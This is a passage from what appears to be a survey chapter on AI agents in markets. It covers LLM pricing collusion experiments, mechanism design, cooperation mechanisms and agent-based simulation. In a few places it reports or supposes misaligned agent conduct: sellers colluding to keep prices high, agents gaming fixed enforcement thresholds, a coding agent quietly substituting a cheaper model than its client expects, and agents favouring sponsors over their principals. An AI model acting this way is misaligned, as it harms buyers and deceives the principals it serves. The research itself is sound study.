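Keppo and colleagues tested whether collusion survives when the sellers differ. Their agents used a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the prompt gave each agent a discount factor of 0.95 (patient) or 0 (impatient). Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

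| Two sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one concerned only with the current round | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both concerned only with the current round | 1.47 | 0% |

The direction of these effects fits the theory, but the size does not. In theory, one impatient seller should be enough to bring prices down to the competitive level. In one run described by Keppo and colleagues, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. According to the demand formula, the impatient seller would have earned the most in that round by charging about 1.55. The mistake cost it less than 1% of its profit, so its results gave little sign that a lower price would be better.

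Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient sellers. They compared prices in every market with the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as sellers are added. With five sellers, prices were only 3% above that two-seller benchmark, and they concluded that collusion had failed. The table uses the correct competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula.

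| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Distance from competitive to monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

Five sellers still charged about 15% more than the competitive price, though their prices had not settled after 1,000 rounds. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, which may be partly a coincidence, since 2.00 is also a round number.

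Price increases can be a misleading measure of collusion. In a check with GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged an average of 2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price, compared with 22% in the DeepSeek market. The GPT-5-mini sellers harmed buyers more but gained less from it, because 2.31 is well above the monopoly price. If both sellers charge their average price, the collusion index is only 14% for GPT-5-mini, compared with 91% for DeepSeek.

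### Sellers from different vendors

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in the same kind of market and varied which models they used. All four models came from their vendors' cheapest range and ran with minimal reasoning. Each mix of models had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The competitive price for four sellers is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
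|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT-5 Nano | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each model | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

In 14 of GPT-5 Nano's 20 runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left, so its negative index does not indicate competition.

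Mixing models did not generally reduce collusion. Lee suggests that Gemini raised prices in mixed markets because it always opened at 3.00 and stopped cutting its price after about 30 rounds. This is plausible, but the effects of individual pairings were not statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixes tested. There is better evidence that prices were lower when all four models were present.

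The sellers that kept prices high gained less than their competitors. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79. The index, calculated separately for each model, was 59% for Gemini and 87% for DeepSeek. An investigator looking for the most profitable seller would have picked DeepSeek and missed that Gemini was keeping prices high.

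### The same model in different deployments

Lee calls collusion "a property of the model". Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because they kept the model fixed and varied how it was deployed. In their main market, products are identical and all buyers choose the cheapest seller.

In one deployment, Gemini 3 Flash set a new price every round after seeing all recent prices, including its rival's. Two such agents kept prices high and left buyers 15% of the gains from trade. In another, the same model saw only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it chose probabilities for 21 possible prices, and the software drew prices from them. Two of these agents moved close to the competitive price, and buyers kept 95% of the gains.

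To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the market with differentiated products. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price had little effect. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full record with a summary, roughly halved the price increase. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

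Hiding prices does not always restore competition. When an agent with the full record faced one that saw only summaries of its own results, the first often returned to a high price and the second learned to sell just below it. The second agent took 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds, while the average price stayed well above cost. This was a single run, but Lee saw a similar division between sellers that keep prices high and sellers that profit from the high prices.

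Firms may adopt these agents even when the agents compete. The deployment that updated every 25 rounds earned 71–72% of total profits against each of four standard learning algorithms, mainly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting.

### Undercutting below cost

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates five firms selling the same product for 365 days. Each firm starts with 500 in cash and pays 1 per unit of stock and 2 a day in overheads. Every customer sees three randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm leaves the market permanently if its cash falls below zero.

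In three runs per model, 87% of firms based on Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those based on GPT 5.4 went bankrupt. The firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost. Average prices then rose to more than three times cost as survivors faced less competition. None of the firms based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and their average price was 1.94 times cost.

Selling below cost could be a mistake here, as it would be in the repeated game above, or it could be a strategy, because a firm that drives out its competitors can charge much more afterwards. Karten and colleagues do not test which explanation is right.

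Undercutting may not be the only cause of bankruptcy. Karten and colleagues told some firms to keep their prices above unit cost whatever their competitors did. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed with each model, even when every firm had this instruction. Overheads and unsold stock can ruin a firm that sells each unit at a small profit, though some agents may also have disobeyed the instruction.

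### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing software in about 2017, before there were LLM sellers. Assad, Clark and colleagues found that margins in places with two competing stations rose after both adopted the software, but not after only one did. In the 2020 version of their study, the rise was 28% in those duopolies and averaged 9% across all adopting stations with a local competitor. Margins did not rise at adopting stations without a local competitor.

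The researchers had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. A station might adopt the software because its local market is changing, and that change could itself affect margins, so they used adoption across the whole brand to predict each station's adoption. This method works only if the brand's decision affects a station's margin solely through the software.

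The difference between markets with one adopter and markets with two is good evidence that the software weakened competition. If it had only forecast demand better, a single adopter or a monopolist should have gained too. But the study had no access to the algorithms, so it does not show how they kept prices high. It also gives no estimate for LLM agents, which respond to prompts and can change their behaviour without years of local data.

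### Strategy or poor exploration

Economists distinguish collusion from high prices that result from a mistake. In collusion, a seller keeps its price high because it would lose more from retaliation than it would gain from undercutting. A seller may also keep its price high by mistake, because it never discovered that undercutting is profitable. For example, a learning program might try a low price a few times, earn little because its rival happened to be testing low prices too, and never try it again. According to Lee's literature review, work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues showed that such poor exploration can produce prices that look collusive.

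A direct test of whether a high price depends on punishment is to wait until prices settle, force one seller to cut its price, and let the others respond. If it does, the others should cut their prices too, by enough to make the first cut unprofitable, and later return to the high price. If they barely react, the seller could have gained by undercutting all along.

The Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment behaved as the punishment account predicts: prices stayed low for a limited period, then gradually rose again. At one setting they examined closely, both programs were playing a best reply to each other in about half the sessions, and the average loss from imperfect replies was only 0.2%. Reducing the discount factor to 0.35 cut the collusion index from over 80% to 16%, as expected if high prices depend on the weight given to future profits. But the index rose slightly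 as the discount factor fell further, which punishment cannot explain. Calvano and colleagues suggest that lowering the discount factor also affected how the programs learned.

Other algorithms can keep prices high without a punishment strategy. In Bichler and colleagues' market with identical products, two UCB programs ended up setting prices near the maximum allowed. UCB learns only from its own profits and has no rule for responding to a rival's past prices. Either program could have nearly doubled its profit by undercutting the other if the other had kept its prices the same.

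The evidence that LLM agents punish price cuts is mixed. Fish and colleagues rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding price wars, and the agent then charged more. This shows that concern about price wars affects prices, but not that the rival would have retaliated. They also found that sellers tended to follow their rival's previous price, with effects that faded over several rounds. This is consistent with punishment, but a seller that only maximized its profit in the current round would do something similar. In the two-seller market, if the rival's price falls from 1.92 to 1.60, the most profitable price for a single round falls from about 1.66 to 1.53.

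*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) argues against the mistake explanation. Its LLM agents, which chose how much to produce instead of a price, did well against opponents that played a fixed equilibrium strategy or responded optimally to recent results. Against each other, they produced less than the competitive amount, which raised prices. Their results against the predictable opponents are evidence that they can optimise, but finding a good reply to such an opponent is easier than working out how another LLM agent would respond to a price cut.

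Lee's results favour inertia. After round 30, Gemini sellers followed only 22% of new undercuts with a price cut of their own in the next round, and Claude sellers only 18%. Yet if three of the four sellers charge the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50. Sellers might react more strongly to a cut that large than to the small ones that usually occurred. Bichler and colleagues also describe a learning algorithm that priced just below an LLM agent's high price and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. The LLM agent took about 200 rounds to give up its high price. Bichler and colleagues avoid calling their high-price outcomes collusion, and say that calling them equilibria would require testing whether a seller could gain by deviating.

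### Which assumption drives each result

Gemini 3 Flash kept prices high in one of Bichler and colleagues' deployments, competed in another, and went bankrupt in most cases in *Agent Bazaar*. The outcome therefore doesn't depend on the model alone, although Lee's comparison shows that the model affects it when the prompt and market stay the same. Some of these experiments test the assumptions behind their results more directly than others.

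| Result | Main assumption behind it | How directly tested |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs keep prices high | Sellers have hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn and care about future profits | Patience varied directly; learning time remains a practical obstacle |
| GPT-4 sellers approach monopoly profits | The prompt stresses long-run profit | Two prompts compared |
| Differences between sellers weaken collusion | Sellers differ in patience or in access to rivals' prices | Each varied separately |
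| Collusion depends on the vendor | Every seller uses a cheap model with minimal reasoning | Models varied, reasoning level not |
| The same model colludes or competes | Agents see either every recent price or only a summary of their own results | Each feature varied, with few runs |
| Sellers undercut one another into bankruptcy | Customers compare several firms, and failed firms never return | Number of firms compared varied, permanent exit not |
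| Petrol margins rise when both stations adopt | A brand's decision affects margins only through the software | Not directly testable |

The bankruptcy result in *Agent Bazaar* is the hardest to reconcile with the others because its setup differs from theirs in many ways. Its firms have limited cash, must buy stock before they know demand, and can gain from a competitor's permanent exit. Running the same agents with unlimited credit would help show whether they sell below cost to remove competitors or because they misjudge the market.

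## Mechanism design for AI agents

The pricing experiments mostly took the rules of the market as given and recorded what the sellers did. Mechanism design instead starts with a desired outcome, such as giving a scarce item to whoever values it most, and works back to rules that make this outcome an equilibrium. A mechanism, such as an auction or a schedule of fines, is a set of rules that turns agents' messages or actions into allocations and payments.

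Designing a mechanism is difficult because participants know things the designer doesn't, such as how much an item is worth to them. A mechanism is incentive compatible if no participant gains by misreporting what it knows. In the strong version, honesty is best whatever the others do. The weaker Bayesian version requires only that honesty is best on average, given what each participant believes about the others and assuming that the others are honest too. A mechanism is individually rational if no participant expects to do worse by taking part than by staying away.

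Designers can limit their search to mechanisms in which honesty is an equilibrium. This is the revelation principle, which *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) traces to work by Gibbard and Myerson in the 1970s. Suppose the highest bidder in an auction pays its own bid, and in equilibrium every bidder offers half of what the item is worth to it. The designer could instead ask bidders for their full values and enter half of each value as a bid. Lying about a value would then have the same effect as changing a bid in the original auction, which can't be profitable because the original bids were an equilibrium.

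### Why honest bids win in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an agent bids for an hour of computing time that is worth 10 to its principal. The table shows the principal's gain from three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | Agent bids 8 | Agent bids 10 | Agent bids 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
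| 12 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The agent's bid determines whether it wins, but the price it pays depends only on its rivals' bids. A bid of 8 would miss a profitable purchase at 9, and a bid of 13 could win at a price above the 10 that the time is worth to the agent. Bidding 10 is never worse than any other bid, so the agent doesn't need to predict how its rivals will bid.

Trade between one buyer and one seller is harder. Suppose a dataset is worth 4 to its owner and 6 to a buyer, and neither knows the other's valuation. A mechanism can make honesty best for both by charging the buyer the seller's reported valuation, 4, and paying the seller the buyer's reported valuation, 6. Neither can improve its own price by lying, but someone has to cover the difference of 2.

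Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other rule solves this problem when it is uncertain in advance whether a trade is worthwhile. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) summarises their theorem as showing that no mechanism for such trades can be Bayesian incentive compatible, efficient, individually rational and free of subsidies at the same time. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best rule without a subsidy allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, and it achieves about 84% of the possible gains. More capable agents cannot recover the rest, because the loss comes from each side's incentive to hide its true value.

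### One bidder under two names

The classical results assume that each participant has a single identity. This assumption matters most in auctions of several items, where Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments extend the second-price rule. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total bids, and each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total for everyone else.

Suppose a bidder values a pair of items at 9, while a rival bids 10 for the pair and has no use for one item alone. If the bidder bids honestly, the rival wins and pays 9. If the bidder instead poses as two bidders, A and B, who each offer 10 for a different item, their total of 20 beats the rival's 10 and both win.

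To find A's payment, the auctioneer removes A and calculates the highest total value the others could get. This is 10, either from giving the rival the pair or from giving B one item. With A present, B's item counts for 10, so A does not appear to reduce the others' total and pays 10 − 10 = 0. The same calculation gives 0 for B. The bidder gets a pair worth 9 for nothing, the seller loses 9 in revenue, and the items go to the participant that values them less.

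The trick can backfire. If the rival had bid 18, A and B would still have won, but each would have paid 8, for a total of 16. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) gives examples of both outcomes and analyses bidders who must decide without knowing the other bids. It also notes that online auctions make false identities much easier to create.

*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that a bidder cannot profit from using false names if the value of an extra item to the other bidders combined falls as they get more items. If the rival had also offered 6 for a single item, A and B would have paid 6 each, or 12 for a pair worth 9. The danger is greatest when items are worth more together, like a flight and a hotel room for the same trip.

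A designer can choose an auction in which bidders never gain by using false names. However, according to *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023), under mild assumptions no such auction with *m* different goods can guarantee more than 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible total value, which is two-thirds for two goods and one-fifth for nine. These are worst cases, and *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) proves that ordinary VCG payments still achieve the best total if all bidders follow a particular cautious rule. Otherwise the auctioneer has to verify the identity of the principal behind each agent, because one principal can run any number of agents.

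### Wrong values, side agreements and unfaithful agents

Honest bidding helps a principal only if the agent knows what the principal wants. Suppose computing time is worth 7 to the principal, but the agent believes it is worth 10. In a second-price auction, the agent will bid 10, beat a rival who bids 8, and pay 8, so the principal loses 1. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that such mistakes could also distort prices so that they no longer reflect what people want.

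Side agreements also undermine the second-price auction. Suppose two principals value an item at 10 and 9, and nobody else bids. Honest bids lead to a price of 9. If the agents agree that the one with the lower value will bid nothing, the other wins for free and they can share the 9 they save. The agreement is stable because of the same rule that makes honest bidding safe: to win, the losing agent would have to pay 10 for an item worth 9 to its principal. Agents may not need to make a deal, since LLM sellers have kept prices high without communicating. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, expects the field to need new definitions of robustness to such collusion.

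Mechanism design also usually treats the participant and its principal as a single party. An agent that favours a sponsor, like the booking assistants on the travel site, breaks this assumption before it bids. A coding agent could break it after the bid if it wins a contract by stating its costs honestly and then does the work with a cheaper model than its client expects.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) requires a mechanism to encourage agents both to report honestly and to behave well afterwards. One way the mechanism can do this is by making an agent's future access depend on its current behaviour. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) considers a designer who knows neither the agents' preferences nor which actions they can take. Such a designer cannot rely on a list of forbidden actions, because the list might omit something the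 agents can do.

### Announced and actual rewards on AITRAP

Agents also need to know which rules are in force. AITRAP, a platform launched in October 2026, has places for 22 agents, which run on different language models and earn credits by adding steps to chains of reasoning. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) compares the rewards AITRAP announced with those it paid. The first author created the platform, so the study had full access to the data but also a conflict of interest.

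On 21 October, the platform announced a tenfold reward for continuing a chain at a depth of four or more steps. The usual reward was 20 credits, so the actual bonus of 180 was close to the 200 implied by the announcement. The conditions for receiving it were a larger problem. Four rules against abuse applied, including one that excluded agents continuing their own work. The platform also withheld the bonus until another agent had built on the continuation, which agents could not have inferred from the announcement.

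Of 354 continuations that met the four conditions, only 36 earned the bonus. No other agent had built on 301 of them, and none of those received it. Lei and Lei could not establish why 17 of the remaining 53 did not receive it either. The average bonus for a continuation that met the four conditions was therefore about 18 credits. Five days after the change, the rules page also still listed 10 credits for two kinds of step that by then earned 40 and 50.

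The study covers one small platform and does not isolate how the agents reacted to the discrepancy. But a proof of incentive compatibility applies only to the rules it analyses, so an operator that relies on one has to check that the software's payments follow those rules.

### Equal budgets and mediated design

To make agent markets fairer, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agent the same amount of their agents-only currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing power or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose envy test for such auctions requires that no participant prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to its own. Suppose two agents start with 100 credits each and one buys tonight's priority slot for 60. The result passes the test if the buyer would not rather have kept all 100 credits and the other agent would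 not rather have the slot and 40 credits.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid better or get more out of the same resources, and that people without agents need some other form of representation. False identities would also be a problem, because each would give its owner another 100 credits. No experiment has tested the proposal yet.

In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) propose intervening earlier, when principals choose their agents. In their example, two principals need agents to negotiate a contract, and one of them can add a tool that looks up market prices. Each principal does best with a cheap model, whatever the other does. With cheap models, the payoffs are as follows.

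| | Principal without the tool | Principal who can add the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool in use | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Tool banned | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

The tool raises its user's payoff by 0.05 and lowers the other principal's by 0.72. A platform that bans it raises the total payoff but leaves the principal who wanted it slightly worse off. A fee of 0.10 for using the tool would also be enough to stop that principal from choosing it.

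A mediator can sometimes change behaviour without collecting or paying anything. In another of their examples, two principals must each choose a format for their agents' messages. Both get −2 if the formats differ. If they match, one principal gets 5 from free-form language and 3 from a structured format, and the other gets the reverse. The mediator promises the first principal a bonus of 6 if it chooses free-form language and the other doesn't. Free-form language is now the first principal's best choice whatever the other does, so the other chooses it too and the mediator never owes the bonus. This works only if the principals believe the promise, and the mediator needs the money in case the second principal makes a mistake. The payoffs in both examples are invented, so the examples show how mediation could work but not how much it would help in practice.

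### Which mechanisms sustain cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several mechanisms by having six language models play four social dilemmas, with instructions to maximise their own points. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

Two of the mechanisms rely on memory. In one, players meet the same partner repeatedly. In the other, they meet new partners and see how those partners behaved before. Under mediation, players may let a mediator with a public plan act for them. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns a player less than defecting. Under contracts, players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a defector must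 pay a cooperating partner 2, cooperation earns 2 and defection earns 1, whatever the other player does. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

Each mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium if repeated interactions are likely enough to continue and reputations include enough history, but universal defection remains an equilibrium. In the table, 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the payoff after selection under the replicator equation.

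| Mechanism | Average over all six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 32% | – |
| Repeated meetings | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Copying success eroded restraint in the shared service, but here it increased cooperation because the mechanisms rewarded cooperation. Part of the initial shortfall came from weaker models. Under mediation, GPT-4o earned 24% of the full-cooperation payoff and the reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash earned 87%. Contracts also divided the gains unevenly, with Gemini without reasoning earning 114% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 earning 56%.

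Each match-up had only three runs, so the averages are more reliable than the results for particular pairs. The experiment carried out every contract and mediator's plan exactly as agreed, so it shows that many models can use a working mechanism but does not test what happens when enforcement fails. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that LLM agents negotiated contracts poorly when their situations were unequal.

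*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested mechanisms under attack. Eighteen agents based on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could accept a trade, reject it, or take the goods without delivering its own. Of the eight conditions, which included contracts, reputation and courts, mediation held up best as disruptive agents joined. Ng and Shen then developed six versions of a prompt for agents that tried to break the mediation. The most successful version reduced honest agents' payoffs by 13.3%, but trade continued. A different mechanism performed best in each of the two studies, which suggests that the ranking of mediation and contracts depends on the setting.

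### Public rules with automatic penalties

Mechanisms can also discourage cooperation that harms outsiders. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated Cournot markets, in which firms choose quantities and total supply determines the price. Two LLM agents sold two products and could collude by each taking over one.

The proposed remedy for collusion is a governance graph, which is a public, machine-readable set of rules. It lists the states a firm can be in, the evidence that moves a firm from one state to another, and the consequences. A firm could be active, warned, fined or suspended, and could return to good standing. A program checked each round for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100%.

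Let Δπ be the extra profit per round from collusion, *p* the probability that evidence triggers a penalty, and *S* the expected loss if it does. Penalties deter a profit-maximising firm if

*pS* ≥ Δπ.

If collusion adds 100 a round and the chance of a penalty is 25%, for example, the penalty has to cost at least 400.

The experiment compared the graph with a market without rules and a market where the prompt simply prohibited collusion. Each condition had 90 runs across six combinations of models. The collusion tier ranges from 0 to 4 and depends on how far firms specialise and dominate products compared with the competitive equilibrium.

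| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion (tier 4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Compared with the market without rules, the graph lowered the average tier by 1.28 standard deviations, a large effect, and the tier fell in all six combinations. The written ban made little difference overall, though with GPT-5 Mini the average tier rose from 2.9 to 3.6.

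These figures probably overstate how much collusion disappeared. The program that issued the penalties looked for domination and specialisation, which also determine the collusion tier, so firms could improve their tier by avoiding these two signals without becoming fully competitive. Profits, which offer a partial check, fell by 16%, but fines may account for some of that drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds. Firms also didn't comply from the start, since 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning, fine or other enforcement action.

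### What contracts cannot cover

A penalty has to depend on something the enforcer can observe. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue that this limits what mechanisms can achieve among self-interested agents. They use the theory of incomplete contracts, in which a contract cannot distinguish all the situations that matter.

In one of their examples, two firms' agents carry out a software project together. A contract can penalise an agent for delivering nothing, but not for low effort, because low effort can't be distinguished from high effort. Suppose high effort costs an agent 3 more than low effort and adds 4 to the project's value, which the firms share equally. The agent gets back only 2, so it chooses low effort. If both agents chose high effort, the project's value would rise by 8, and each firm would receive 4 at a cost of 3, leaving it better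 off by 1.

For the general result, let *W**(ω) be the highest total payoff possible in situation ω, and *W*ₘ(ω) the total in the best equilibrium that mechanism *M* allows among self-interested agents. The cooperation gap is the average difference,

Δ(*M*) = E[*W**(ω) − *W*ₘ(ω)].

Huang and colleagues prove that the loss Δ(*M*) is at least some fixed positive amount for every mechanism in the class they consider, so designers cannot make it arbitrarily small by improving the mechanism.

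The proof assumes that under every mechanism in the class, there is some chance that none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium. A loss then follows almost by definition, so the important question is when the assumption holds. It fails if the contract can cover everything relevant, or if the designer can offer unlimited payments for the right outcome. In the software example, high effort would be an equilibrium if the project's value could be measured and the contract paid each firm a bonus of 2 when that value showed that both agents had worked hard. The abstract on the conference page for *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* claims a loss that no "common" mechanism can eliminate, while the earlier version used "realistic" instead of "common".

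Huang and colleagues propose prosocial agents, which maximise their own payoff plus λ times the group's total. In the software example, high effort lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the group's total by 1, so an agent with λ above 1 would choose high effort without a contract.

They tested this with five models in a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort. The table shows how much of the best possible total payoff the agents achieved. Some agents were told to maximise their own payoff, some to maximise the group's, and some were given neither instruction.

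| Contract | Selfish instruction | Neither | Prosocial instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9% | 100% |
| Negotiated but not enforced | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Negotiated and enforced by software | 39% | 87% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues found a gap of 60 percentage points between agents told to be selfish and agents told to be prosocial when contracts were enforced. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is best if the other player also cooperates, the gap was 68 points. Without hidden effort, it fell to 16 points in both games and was not statistically significant, which supports the claim that hidden effort limits what contracts can do. But agents given neither instruction came close to the best total after negotiating, even without enforcement, so the 60-point gap describes agents told to be selfish.

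Contracts can also fail because agents write them badly. In a fishing game where an ideal contract was possible, the models often set catch limits far below what the lake could sustain. They renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract was wasteful.

Prosocial agents move the original problem to an earlier step, when principals choose their agents. In the software example, each firm gains 1 when both agents work hard. If one firm switches to a selfish agent and the other doesn't, the first gains 2 and the other loses 1. Huang and colleagues accept that a single selfish agent can cause cooperation to collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's code for prosociality before cooperating, which would require the same transparency as a program equilibrium.

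## Agent-based simulation with rules and with language models

A proof about a mechanism applies only when its assumptions hold. A modeller can simulate a market to find out what happens when its agents misread offers, run short of cash or talk to one another.

### The steps of a simulation

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested language models in a market small enough to follow by hand. The steps below run the same market with much simpler traders, which make random offers but never trade at a loss.

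1. Initial state: four buyers value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers can supply it at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each can trade once, and nobody has made an offer yet.
2. Order of action: the program picks a trader at random.
3. Decision rule: a buyer bids a random amount between 0 and its value, and a seller asks for a random amount between its cost and 100.
4. Interaction: if the new offer meets the best offer on the other side, the two trade at the price already on offer. If not, it stands only if it beats the best offer on its own side.
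5. Update: the pair that traded leaves, and the program returns to step 2 until time runs out.
6. Measurement: the program adds up the gains from trade, which are each buyer's value minus its seller's cost, and divides them by the highest possible total. The result is the market's efficiency.
7. Repetition: the program runs the market again with a different random seed, the number that determines all its random draws.

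The highest possible total gain is 120, which the market reaches when the three buyers who value the good most trade with the three cheapest sellers. In an unlucky run, the buyer who values the good at 50 might trade with the cheapest seller, the next buyer with the next seller, and so on. Four trades then take place instead of three, but the total gain is only 85, an efficiency of 71%.

These runs differ only in their random draws, so a single run is weak evidence. If efficiency has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across runs, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 20/√10, or about 6 points. With 100 runs, the standard error falls to 2 points.

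The order in which agents act can also affect the result. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic loop in which all agents choose in parallel from the same information. If one computing slot is free, two agents may both request it, whereas if they acted in turn, the second would see that the slot was taken.

### When to simulate and when to solve

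Unlike an equilibrium calculation, a simulation starts from a particular state and computes how it changes over time, so it also works for populations that never reach equilibrium. It can include delays, limited cash and many different kinds of agent, and it shows what happens along the way. A provider needs this kind of model to find out whether its service will fail on Monday morning.

Equilibrium analysis is better than simulation for a simple game whose players have time to adjust. The formula for how patient sellers must be to sustain high prices covers any number of sellers, while a simulation would need new runs for each number and each level of patience. A simulated outcome may also look stable only because the run was short. If an agent charges too little throughout a two-week simulation, the shop's owner might replace it in the third week. Empirical game-theoretic analysis combines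 simulation with equilibrium analysis.

### Traders without intelligence

The market in the example is a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can both make offers at any time. Vernon Smith's laboratory experiments in 1962 showed that prices in such markets quickly approach equilibrium, even though each person knows only their own value or cost. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Gode and Sunder tested how much intelligence this takes by replacing the people with programs that made random offers. One of the two versions could not trade at a loss. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the efficiency they measured in five markets.

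| Market | Random, losses possible | Random, no losses | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 76.7% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 86.0% | 97.1% | 90.2% |

Random traders that could not make a loss did better than people in three of the five markets. They do well because a buyer with a value of 100 bids 50 on average, while a buyer with a value of 50 bids 25. The buyers who value the good most therefore tend to trade first, and so do the sellers with the lowest costs. As they leave, the range of possible prices narrows, and the last trades of the day are usually close to the equilibrium price.

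Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat object that the ban on losses describes how the traders behave and is not a market rule, because no auctioneer knows what a good is worth to each buyer. They also show that the simulated traders' prices keep swinging widely within each day, with a typical standard deviation of 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people.

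Gode and Sunder's result also depends on letting traders keep drawing new random offers, so that a buyer who bids too low gets another chance. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* finds that without these repeated draws, avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient, though the double auction still does better than other sequential rules. Gode and Sunder's experiment is good evidence that traders do not need to be clever for a market to work well, but they do need to know what the good is worth to them. An AI agent may not know this, because it may be wrong about what its principal wants.

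### Replacing the rule with a language model

In a simulation with LLM agents, a prompt and a model replace the decision rule in step 3. The agents can then negotiate, remember past deals and respond to situations that the modeller did not foresee. They also take far more money and time to run than rule-based agents. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, estimates that a single run with a thousand agents can cost up to tens of dollars and take up to tens of hours.

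Itkin's alternative needs less computation. It asks the model a few hundred to a few thousand questions, fits a simple formula to the answers and simulates the formula. If every agent reacts to the same population-wide figure, such as inflation, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of agents. If agents react to their neighbours, a formula for the average agent can stay wrong however large the population is.

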